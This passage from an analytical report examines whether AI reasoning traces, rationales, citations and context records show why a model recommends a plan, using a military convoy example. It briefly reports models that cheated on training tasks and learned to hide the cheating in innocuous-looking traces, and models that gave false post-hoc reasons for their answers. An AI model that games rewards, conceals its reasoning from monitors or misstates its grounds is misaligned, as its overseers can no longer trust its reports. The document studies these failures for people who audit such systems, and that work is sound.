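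Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not prove a trace was faithful, because they had no independent view of how the model reached its answers. Each experiment could rule out only one way a trace might be unfaithful. An answer can depend on the trace and also on something the trace leaves out.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests individual reasoning steps, counting a step as necessary if removing it changes the answer. It covers 16 recent models, and in the general-purpose ones, steps were necessary less than 18 percent of the time. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, the figure was 74 to 88 percent on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent on medical questions. The paper calls dispensable reasoning "decorative", which is probably too harsh. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model may have two routes to the same answer,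 and blocking one changes nothing even if the model was using both. The medical result still matters to military readers because many staff questions, like medical ones, depend more on recalling knowledge than on calculation.

Removing steps also produces odd texts that the model would never have generated itself. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by leaving the trace intact. They stop it at each step, let the model finish it 50 times from there, and count how often it reaches its original answer. If V(s) is that share before a step a, and Q(s, a) the share after it, the step's importance is

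A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one geometry problem, the trace contained two similar doubts. Considering a possible error in the problem setup left the probability of the final answer unchanged, but considering a possible error in the coordinates of point A uncovered a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

The wording did not show which doubt mattered. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. The traces came from small Qwen models working on mathematics, so the numbers may not carry over to a staff plan, but the difficulty of finding the important steps probably does. A commander with two minutes to check a trace will look at the sentence that seems decisive, which may not be the one that determined the answer.

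### Asking "why?" afterwards

Rationales do worse than traces. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists on which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then planted a sentence in the trace telling the model to leave that item out, giving either an absurd reason, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The item appeared in more than 99 percent of lists without the planted sentence and in 7 to 44 percent with it, depending on the model and the reason. This is strong evidence that a trace can steer an answer.

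Next, the researchers asked why the item was missing. The models disclosed the absurd reason in 1 to 18 percent of replies and the plausible one in 14 to 71 percent. The other replies often gave a respectable reason that had played no part, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the paper reports as many follow-up replies as lists, which suggests that some questions were about an item still on the list. The setup is also artificial, because the researchers wrote the decisive sentence. Even so, an officer who can see the trace should read it before asking the model for its reasons.

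### Better answers are not better explanations

Reasoning before answering is still useful. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked for a course of action in each. In the five models that could run with or without explicit reasoning, using it raised decision quality by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compliance with the law of war by 3.8 percentage points. Decision quality covered the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of friendly troops. Three language models scored the responses, using checklists based on the work of military law experts.

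The gain in decision quality is only a fifth of a point on the underlying ten-point rubric and might be noise. The gain in compliance is more convincing because all five models improved, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Both gains call for some caution because two of the three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models being scored.

A commander can't tell from the comparison whether the reasoning explains the plan. The judges scored what the models recommended, and in this comparison nobody planted a cue or altered a trace to see what the recommendation depended on. A model may have identified a hospital in its trace and therefore chosen another target, or a few sentences about protected sites may have made lawful plans more likely, whatever those sentences concluded. Li and colleagues read the traces and lean towards something like the second account, because they believe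 legal considerations help merely by being in the context.

Earlier evidence also suggests that the usefulness of reasoning and the faithfulness of the trace do not always go together. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on a set of logic questions by only one point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except algebra. On a sentence-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, but the answers still depended on the trace more than they did on several tasks where reasoning helped. A force has good reason to switch reasoning on, but the improvement is not evidence that the trace gives the real grounds for a plan.

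### Checking an argument on its merits

A good reply to all this is that the operator wants to know whether the road is safe, not how the model works. Barez and colleagues give a medical version of this argument. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook reasoning. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can still use it to verify the diagnosis. But Barez and colleagues worry that such explanations invite too much trust and hide systematic errors.

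The reply is right when the operator can check every premise against a source other than the model, the conclusion follows from those premises alone, and there is time to check both. The recruiter with the regulation and the applicant's file can meet these conditions. So can an officer checking a fuel calculation, since anyone can redo the arithmetic.

The convoy recommendation fails on the second condition. An officer could check the engineers' rating and the weight of the trucks, find nothing wrong, and still not learn that the argument omits the patrol report. Explanations of choices between courses of action often have this problem, because a paragraph includes only a few of dozens of considerations. If the model could have written an equally good paragraph for the southern road, its paragraph for the northern road is weak evidence for choosing that road. Readers tend to find such paragraphs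 persuasive whether or not the answer is right.

A second defence, specific to traces, is that on a hard problem the model may need the trace to hold intermediate results, so the text has to contain some of the real work. Barez and colleagues cite research at OpenAI in which traces revealed that models were cheating on their training tasks. But when the researchers penalised incriminating traces during training, the models learned to generate harmless-looking ones and kept cheating. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its latest model had become harder to monitor. An operator should still act on an alarming sentence in a trace, but a new model version may be more or less likely to produce one when something is wrong.

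### Reading the model's internal state

Some methods examine the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer instead of the text it writes. A probe is a small program trained to detect whether those numbers encode a certain piece of information. Activation patching copies some of the numbers from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes, which gives evidence about what causes the answer. Attribution graphs try to trace the path from input to output through the features the model uses.

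These methods can reveal reasoning that a trace leaves out. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a plausible derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal state showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards to find an intermediate value that would fit. In the convoy example, a similar analysis might show that the model chose the route because of the commander's stated preference rather than the bridge rating.

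No operator can get that finding today. The detailed methods need a great deal of computing and scale poorly to the largest models, while those that need less, such as probes, mostly show correlations. Most methods analyse one token at a time, but a reason for choosing a road spans many words. Even experts find the results hard to interpret, and the results usually arrive long after the answer. The methods also require access to the model's internals, which suppliers of closed models rarely give their customers. For now, they are more useful to the people who build and test a model than to an officer who has to choose a road quickly.

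## Retrieved documents and citations

A citation points to something outside the model that somebody else wrote, such as the engineers' report. An officer who cannot see inside the model can still open that report. But a model can cite a retrieved document only if a search program has put it in the context, so the value of citations depends heavily on that search.

### From a question to five passages

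Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a retrieval system for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance photographs by comparing them with long technical manuals. The system runs on a single workstation without a network connection, because security rules forbid sending classified images or doctrine to outside servers.

The software prepares the manuals in advance. It cuts the text into passages of 1,024 tokens, each repeating the last 128 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence on a boundary usually appears whole in at least one passage. Other programs caption the diagrams and read their labels. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software stores each list with the document's title and the page number.

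When an analyst asks a question, the system finds passages in four steps:

1. The embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, q. The software compares q with the list d for each passage by computing the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), and takes the 20 passages with the highest values.
2. A second model, the re-ranker, reads the question together with each of the 20 passages and gives each a new score. This is slower but more precise, because the first step computed the two lists separately.
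3. The software discards passages that score below 0.1.
4. It places at most five of the remaining passages in the context, along with the question, the earlier conversation, and instructions to rely on the sources and name them.

The limit is five passages because adding more can make an answer worse. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long context.

Dantas and colleagues write that the design ensures every response is traceable to its sources. However, the software can only trace each passage to a page. Whether a sentence in the answer follows from the passage it cites depends on the model, and they plan to add an automatic check for this.

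### What the Brazilian pilot measured

Four analysts with access to the manual answered ten multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas, and the system answered the same ten. The paper's abstract reports that the system matched the human score of 8 out of 10 and took 7.1 minutes, against a human average of 26.5. But the full results show that three analysts got all ten right and only the fourth scored 8, in 15 minutes, so the system matched the lowest-scoring analyst in about half the time.

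No analyst used the assistant, so the pilot cannot show whether citations helped anyone work faster or catch a mistake. The scores count only correct answer letters, not citations. The questions also covered fundamentals that might have been in the models' training data, and the researchers did not test the models without the manual. They plan a second phase in which the analysts use the assistant.

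The pilot is more informative about the drawbacks of a written justification. Dantas and colleagues ran three models twice, once asking for only the letter of the answer and once also asking for a justification of two to four lines.

| Model | Letter only | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5:14b | 8 of 10 in 7.1 minutes | 8 of 10 in 20.3 minutes |
| deepseek-r1:14b | 8 of 10 in 23.7 minutes | 8 of 10 in 38.0 minutes |
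| llama3.1:8b | 7 of 10 in 0.5 minutes | 5 of 10 in 7.4 minutes |

Adding a justification took the first model, which the researchers prefer, about 79 seconds more per question and left its score unchanged. The headline time of 7.1 minutes is for answers given as letters, without justifications. With justifications, the system took longer than the fastest analyst did with the manual. Much of the delay came from the hardware, since the two larger models did not fit in the workstation's graphics memory, and a justification would take far less time on a bigger machine.

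The smallest model answered two fewer of the ten questions correctly when it had to justify its answers. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the justification may have led to the wrong final choice. This is plausible, since a reasoning trace can influence the answer, but the runs with justifications also sampled words more randomly, and so small a difference could easily be chance. It would be rash to switch justifications off on this evidence, because an analyst who sees only the letter of the chosen answer has nothing to check.

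### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of citation quality that are still in use. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Suppose the logistics officer receives this answer:

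| Sentence | Source cited | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The northern road is 30 km shorter than the southern road. | Route survey | Yes |
| The bridge on it can take 40 tonnes. | Engineers' report | Yes |
| The loaded trucks weigh 30 tonnes. | Engineers' report | No, it does not mention the trucks |
| The convoy can arrive by 1100. | None | |

Two of the three citations support their sentences, so precision is 67 percent. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50 percent.

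Either measure is easy to raise without improving the other. Citing every document after every sentence would raise recall but sharply lower precision. Deleting the third citation would raise precision to 100 percent and leave recall at 50 percent, but the officer would know no more than before. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), an entry in a public evaluation of retrieval systems, points out that the current scoring rules allow the same trick. A supplier who advertises only one of the two figures has therefore said little about citation quality.

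For sentences with several citations, Liu and colleagues also gave credit to a citation that supports only part of the sentence if the citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) adds a measure called citation thoroughness, the share of possible accurate citations that an answer gives. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and ten accurate citations were possible, so citation accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. Thoroughness still counts only sources that agree with the answer. A document that contradicts a sentence lowers none of these scores if the answer doesn't cite it.

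### How often citations hold up

Liu and colleagues had people check answers from four search engines of early 2023, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, on 1,450 varied queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences in an answer (recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The answers that seemed most helpful often had inaccurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that systems that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but included a lot of irrelevant text.

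Those figures are old, but later ones aren't clearly better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim, because most unsupported claims have one too.

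When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed as relevant as before. The researchers think that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. The direction of the change deserves more weight than the exact percentages, because the researchers give no counts for each level and report results for only two models.

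The scoring was also strict. A language model judged the claims and counted any it was unsure about as unsupported. The software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This probably penalized some citations for sentences they were not meant to support, but it matches how people read a paragraph with a single citation at the end.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied ordinary use through conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also ran further tests on the same companies' models, and split the answers into single claims. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases. Other citations in the same answer supported many more claims. On three of the four platforms, between 14 and 53 percent of claims had support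 only in pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in anything the search found. The researchers again used language models as judges, which agreed with human checkers on 93 percent of a sample.

Claims with no support were also the least accurate, scoring 2.84 out of 5 on ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A reader can't distinguish an unsupported claim from a supported claim whose source the answer didn't cite, because both appear without a useful citation. The software still has the search results, so it could look for the missing source.

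Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, and a 2026 benchmark on which the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality. The results depend heavily on the questions, the judge and what counts as support.

None of this measures how well a model cites a headquarters' own documents. Onweller and colleagues explicitly leave out systems that search internal collections. A model may cite a few hundred vetted manuals more accurately than the open web, or less accurately because of their jargon. A staff could find out by checking a random sample of its own system's citations by hand. If 80 of 100 were correct, the system's overall citation accuracy would probably be between about 72 and 88 percent.

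### Citations attached to a settled answer

A citation can support a sentence without showing where the sentence came from. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this and then cite any passage that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Some systems fail this test by design because they search for citations only after the answer is complete.

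To test systems that generate the answer and its citations together, Wallat and colleagues used a planted phrase:

1. The model answers a question from a handful of passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from the answer to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

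Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers, would switch its citation to another passage after a few words were added to that passage. The originally cited passage normally stayed in the context, so if citations were based on meaning, they should rarely have changed. The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

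The last figure is especially hard to interpret, because the model may well cite a passage again without any planted phrase if it has already cited it once. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and added the missing comparison, a run without the planted words. In this third condition, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. It cited the same passage 100 percent of the time without the planted words, so the high rate came from how the test selected passages.

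The result for relevant but uncited passages still held in the comparison. The planted words attracted the citation for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9 percent on a set using other web pages. These rates are far below 57 percent, but the models and scoring differed. Command R+ also generated an answer without citations before producing a version with them, which may have encouraged post-rationalisation.

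In one case, the small model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still in the context.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply be following instructions to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. The test is better evidence that citations sometimes follow wording than that the answer came from the model's memory. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, which suggests that improving a system's answers won't by itself fix its citations.

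An officer who only wants the bridge's limit can read it in the engineers' report, however the model arrived at the number. But if the engineers withdraw the report, the citations may not show which recommendations are now in doubt, because a recommendation may cite the report without depending on it, or depend on it without citing it. Finding out requires running the model again without the report.

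### When every citation checks out

Suppose the patrol report with the 25-tonne limit was in the document store all along, and the convoy officer's system works like the Brazilian one. The search might then produce this ranking, in which the scores are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Age | Score | Reaches the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers' report, bridge section | 38 hours | 0.93 | Yes |
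| 2 | Engineers' report, next passage | 38 hours | 0.88 | Yes |
| 3 | Route survey | 3 weeks | 0.81 | Yes |
| 4 | Movement order with truck weights | 10 hours | 0.74 | Yes |
| 5 | Doctrine on convoy spacing | 4 years | 0.69 | Yes |
| 6 | Patrol report | 6 hours | 0.66 | No |

The patrol report scores well above the 0.1 threshold and is left out only because of the limit of five passages. The score reflects how well a passage matches the question and doesn't favor recent reports. The patrol may have written "crossing at the mill, 25 t" without naming the road. The engineers' report also takes up two of the five places because it is longer than one passage and the Brazilian software removes only exact duplicates.

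The model can now write an answer in which every sentence has a citation and every citation supports its sentence. Citation precision and recall are both 100 percent, but a reader who opened every source would still not learn that the trucks are too heavy for the bridge.

Real systems lose evidence in much the same way. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a relevance filter rejected 13 or 14 of every 15 passages when a question required combining several facts. A passage with only one of those facts doesn't answer the question alone, so the filter classified it as irrelevant. The system with this filter still had the highest worst-case score for faithfulness to its sources, 0.812 against 0.750 and 0.714 for two alternatives. A system can therefore score well on faithfulness even if it has discarded important evidence.

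*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a search program cannot retrieve from evidence that the model never searches for. Keeping a list of unanswered sub-questions reduced the number of failures caused by missing evidence from 382 to 234 on one test set, though the model then more often settled a sub-question too early or declined to answer. For the convoy, the missing sub-question is "has anyone reported on this bridge since the engineers?" A system that had searched for the answer would probably have ranked the patrol report first.

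A model may leave retrieved evidence out of its answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o scored 65.3 percent for completeness on points that experts considered essential when it cited the supporting passage, and 60.6 percent when it had the passage in its context but did not cite it. The difference is modest, but it means that raising the limit from five to six would not guarantee that the patrol's figure appears in the recommendation.

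Two common safeguards don't help much with omissions. The first is to instruct the model to answer only from the passages and to decline otherwise. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model with this instruction declined in all 147 runs where its passages were all off topic. But the convoy's passages are on topic and seem sufficient, so the instruction would not cause the model to decline. The second safeguard is to have another model check the answer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for one such judge, which is used in production on medical notes. They explicitly tell it not to flag missing information as an error. Even with better instructions, a judge that received only the same five passages could not detect that the patrol report was missing.

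A correctly cited source may also be out of date. The Brazilian software stores each passage with a title, page number, passage type and identifier, but apparently no date. This is tolerable for manuals, because a new edition replaces the old one and the software discards its saved search results when somebody uploads a new version. But nobody withdraws the engineers' field report when a patrol measures a lower limit, so both reports stay in the store and the model can cite either.

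Finally, the source can be current and the fact correct while the conclusion doesn't follow. The engineers may have given 40 tonnes as the limit for one vehicle at a time, but the plan sends the trucks across in a column. Models also sometimes conclude that something didn't happen because the source doesn't mention it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the retrieved text covered a company's activities in 2018 but not its fundraising, and the model concluded that it had raised no money. A model could likewise read a report that doesn't discuss damage and state that "the bridge is undamaged". A reader could catch that mistake by opening the source, but "the northern road is the better choice" is harder to check because no document contains that judgment.

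### Showing what the search left out

A citation display normally lists only what the answer used. It could also describe the search, and most of the necessary information already exists because the software has just ranked 20 passages. For the convoy, a few lines would be enough:

> The 5 passages used for this answer, out of 20 retrieved, are between 10 hours and 4 years old. The bridge limit of 40 tonnes comes from an engineers' report that is 38 hours old. A newer patrol report, which is 6 hours old and was not used, conflicts with this, giving a limit of 25 tonnes.

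The last line would stop the convoy, and it is the hardest to produce. The date range is the easiest, but it requires the store to record when someone observed a thing, because an upload date can make an old observation look new. The date range also has to include the age of the fact that matters most. Here the overall range runs to four years because of a page of doctrine, and the officer learns nothing useful from that.

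If the system listed all 15 rejected passages, the patrol report would still be easy to miss. A better rule is to show only rejected passages that are newer than the cited source and concern the same bridge. If staff tag reports with a place and time, ordinary software can apply this rule without a language model.

To find conflicts, the system must compare each factual statement with each rejected passage, so four statements and 15 passages make 60 comparisons. The smallest model in the Brazilian pilot took about three seconds per short answer, so it would need three minutes for this on the same workstation, but it also got at least three questions in ten wrong. A false alarm might lead the officer to call the patrol unnecessarily. A missed conflict is worse if the display has led the officer to expect a warning, so "no conflict found in these 20 passages" is safer wording than "no conflicts".

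The display can't show a report that ranked 21st or never reached the store, so the officer also needs to know about gaps such as the delay in patrol reports.

Official descriptions of GenAI.mil offer less detail. In its launch release, the War Department (2025), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, said the platform's version of Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation and Google Search "to ensure outputs are reliable". The release does not describe what citations users see, or whether they include dates and page numbers. Retrieval can reduce invented answers, but it does not guarantee reliable ones. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, the cited page supported the claim less than half the time for both Google models tested, though the tests did not use GenAI.mil's set-up.

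The platform has since added versions of Grok and ChatGPT. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents this as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing models is a reasonable way to catch one that has misread a source, but if all three receive the same outdated engineers' report, their agreement is not evidence of the bridge's current condition. Personnel can also build their own assistants for unclassified work with a tool that Google announced in March (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). Before relying on one of these assistants, a user should ask its builder how many passages the assistant keeps and whether they carry dates.

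## Records of the context and tests of what mattered

An answer's citations cover only part of what the model received. The commander's stated preference, or a passage that the answer doesn't cite, can also change the answer. A context record stores the whole context, including where each item came from and how old it was. The officer can use it to see what the model received, and an investigator can use it to run the model again with parts removed.

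### What a context record contains

Without labels, a commander's order and a paragraph from an old manual reach the model as similar-looking stretches of text. Making the context explicit means labelling each item with its source, time, version and authority before it enters the context, then storing the labelled set with the answer. For the convoy, part of the record might look like this:

| Item | Kind | Source | Time | Version | Authority |
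|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the supplies, arriving by 1200 | Order | Brigade headquarters | 12 hours ago | Second, replaces the first | Binding |
| Use the northern road if possible | Intent | Commander | 11 hours ago | First | A preference |
| Never load a bridge beyond its rating | Constraint | Engineer regulations | 2 years ago | Fourth edition | Binding |
| The northern bridge can take 40 tonnes | Report | Engineers | Observed 38 hours ago | First | Measured on site |
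| The northern route takes five hours | Tool result | Route planner | 2 minutes ago | Map from March | A calculation |

The time given for a report should be when the observation was made, not when the report was uploaded. The authority column separates what the staff must obey from what it should weigh. It should also label summaries, because otherwise a staff digest of the engineers' report looks like a second source.

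A label such as "38 hours old" is just more text in the model's context, and the model may give it no weight. The officer can still read it in the stored record.

To run the model again, an investigator also needs the exact wording and order of the items, the model version, the sampling settings and a list of the tools the model could have called but didn't. These records take up little space. Five passages of 1,024 tokens take about 20 kilobytes, so a headquarters that asked a thousand questions a day would add about 20 megabytes a day. Keeping the records secret is probably harder than storing them, because a record that puts orders, intentions and intelligence together needs at least as much protection as its most sensitive item.

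### Tracing a change through a command system

Australian and US defence researchers built a working version of such a record before language models were in wide use. Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues describe it in *But Why?*, a paper in the workshop collection *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Their command system, Allied IMPACT (AIM), was designed to let one operator supervise more than a dozen uncrewed vehicles. Several AI programs fed into it, and a single new piece of information could change the map, the limits on the vehicles and the operator's options, so it was hard to work out afterwards what had caused each change.

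The researchers used PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing how something came about. PROV records entities, such as reports, assessments and tasks, the activities that use or produce them, and the people, vehicles or programs responsible, which it calls agents. In PROV, the model is the agent that carried out the activity "recommend a route", which used one entity, the engineers' report, and produced another, the recommendation.

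In AIM, one component listened to the messages passing between all the others and recorded these links as they arose. The main example begins with an update to an intelligence report, after which the system suggests reassessing an aircraft's task. To explain the suggestion, the software works in four steps:

1. It starts from the reassessment and follows the links backwards to everything that contributed to it.
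2. It arranges what it finds as a central statement with supporting details beneath it.
3. It removes details according to a model of what the operator already knows and how busy they are.
4. It notifies the operator that an explanation is ready. An animated narrator then talks through the sequence of events, with the places and vehicles involved highlighted on a map.

The same links can also be followed forwards. If the engineers withdraw their report, software can find every recommendation that used it and alert the people acting on them, including a convoy commander already on the road. The patrol report would be harder to handle than AIM's example because it is a new document rather than an update to an old one. A person or program would first have to recognise that both reports are about the same bridge.

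Wark and colleagues demonstrated the system but reported no test of whether operators understood more or decided better with it. In another paper in the collection, Vered and colleagues found that people who could choose which parts of an agent's reasoning to open performed as well as people who had to go through it in a fixed order, with a lower workload. So a full context record is probably best kept one click away.

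PROV is less informative about a language model than about AIM, which consisted of many components that sent each other messages. A language model takes in its whole context at once, so the record would show five passages going in and a recommendation coming out. It would mark all five passages as "used", even if one decided the answer and another made no difference.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

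Current systems often fetch reports and tool results through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024. It gives applications a common way to request material from other programs, called servers, so developers don't have to write a new connection for every database. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a server can offer resources (data for the user or the model), prompts (templates for messages) and tools (functions the model can call). In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. That figure doesn't show how many people use MCP, but the protocol is clearly common.

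A standard for delivering context doesn't automatically produce a record of that context. MCP's *Architecture Overview* states that the protocol "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs or manage the provided context". A server can send the engineers' report intact, and the application can then shorten it, merge it with other text or leave it out. Only the application has the final version that went to the model, so the application has to store it.

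The labels also contain little information. The Model Context Protocol specification describes optional annotations for a resource's intended audience, its importance on a scale from 0 to 1, and when it was last modified. The modification date changes if a clerk corrects a spelling mistake in the engineers' report, so it doesn't show when someone observed the bridge. None of these annotations covers who observed the bridge or what authority the report has. A force could put this information in the text of its documents, but it would have to agree on its own format.

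The July version makes a stored request easier to understand by itself. It drops sessions, in which a server kept information from earlier exchanges with a client. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity, and a server that needs to connect several calls gives the model an explicit reference to pass back. But responses can now specify how long the application may reuse a saved copy, so a record needs both the time the software fetched a report and the time the model received it.

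The same version begins to phase out the protocol's logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, recommends general logging tools instead. The change matters little for this report, because the feature carried messages from servers to applications and did not record what reached the model.

### When more context lowers accuracy

Connecting a model to outside sources can lower its performance, which matters to a staff that could connect dozens. *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models on 25 sets of questions, with and without material fetched through MCP. When the models used the tools, their performance fell by an average of 9.5 percent, and they had to process 3 to 236 times as much text.

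The 9.5 percent is a relative decline, not a drop of 9.5 percentage points. It averages declines of 1.4 percent for completing everyday descriptions, 10.2 percent for reasoning and 17.0 percent for writing code. The coding figure doesn't match the scores printed in the paper, which give a decline of about 14 percent. With that correction, the overall average would be about 8.5 percent. The models also differed on reasoning, where GPT-4 improved by 4.2 percent with the tools and Qwen-2.5 got 18.6 percent worse.

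The test questions came from existing benchmarks, such as law school admission tests and short programming exercises, that a model can usually answer without looking anything up. The researchers told the models to use the tools regardless, and counted only the runs in which they did. The result is therefore good evidence that unnecessary material can do harm, at least to models of 2025, but poor evidence about a question like the convoy's, because no model can know the state of a bridge from its training.

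More worrying for a headquarters, the study also found that five of the six models called a suitable tool in only 10 to 53 percent of their first replies to questions that required current information. The sixth, Llama-4, always did. Newer models may well do better, but a record that lists only what the model fetched would hide this failure. If the record also shows that the model could have searched patrol reports but didn't, the officer can run the search themselves.

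### Verifying which version the model received

Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, propose a stricter record of the documents behind an answer. Their software keeps documents in a vault and releases only those marked as published. In its "governed" mode, someone other than the author has to approve each version first. By default, the software approves new documents automatically, so a force would have to switch the approval rule on.

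To make changes detectable, ContextNest uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character of the text produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same one. For version n of a document, the software computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ : content hash : version number : editor : time)

where H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the code for the version before. If someone later alters version 3, or its date, the stored code for version 3 no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. Each time anyone publishes a document, the software also stores a checkpoint, which lists the current version of every document in the vault.

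When a model requests a document, the software logs the version, the checkpoint, the author, the last edit and the time of access. Months later, an examiner can restore the exact text. For live data, such as the result of a database query, the basic design keeps only a hash, which can verify a copy of the data but not recreate it. An optional extension stores the data itself. The paper describes an auditor using this extension after six months, and military investigations can also take far longer than a month. But by default the software deletes the data after 30 days unless someone has approved it as a document or marked it for keeping.

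Sulpovar and colleagues define traceability as having records of exactly the context that informed an output. The log falls short of that because it lists only what the vault supplied. The application may have added text from elsewhere, and some of the vault's documents may have had no effect on the answer.

The evidence that ContextNest improves answers is thin. The researchers tested it on 30 questions about facts that differed between current and archived documents. When ContextNest selected documents by tag, 29 answers (97 percent) were correct. With an ordinary keyword search, 28 (93 percent) were correct when the search could also find archived versions and 27 (90 percent) when it could not. The keyword search did slightly better with archived versions than without them, so outdated documents cannot explain most of the gap between it and ContextNest. On an earlier set of ten questions,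 the keyword search produced one more correct answer than ContextNest. The researchers have planned but not yet run a test of whether the software detects tampering. The lead author works for the company that develops it.

A second experiment gives a better reason to keep records. The researchers ran 50 queries 20 times each on 1,060 documents. With an embedding-based search, like the first step of the Brazilian system, 40 of the queries returned different documents on different runs. The researchers caused some of this variation by choosing a low-effort search setting and rebuilding the index in a different order every five runs. Even so, repeating a search later may not return the same passages, so the system has to store them, or at least their exact versions, when it gives the answer.

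ContextNest would not save the convoy, because the patrol report is a separate document and every version check would succeed. Governed mode could make things worse. If the 6-hour-old patrol report is waiting for a reviewer, the model receives the approved 38-hour-old report instead. A force that wants approval rules for doctrine may need to let unapproved field reports through with a label such as "unconfirmed".

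### Removing one passage at a time

A record shows what could have influenced an answer. Context attribution measures what did, by changing the context and running the model again. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn. If y is the answer and c the full context, the score of passage i is

sᵢ = P(y | c) − P(y | c without passage i)

Suppose the convoy officer's model received an engineers' report, a route survey, a movement order, a page of doctrine and a weather forecast. Given all five, it recommends the northern road with a probability of 0.90, a number invented for this example.

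| Passage removed | Probability of "north" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Engineers' report | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Weather forecast | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The recommendation depends heavily on the engineers' report and hardly at all on the forecast, so an officer with time for one phone call should use it to check the bridge. The 0.90 is the probability that the model will output "north". It doesn't measure how safe the northern road is, and the 0.55 would be the same if the report were wrong.

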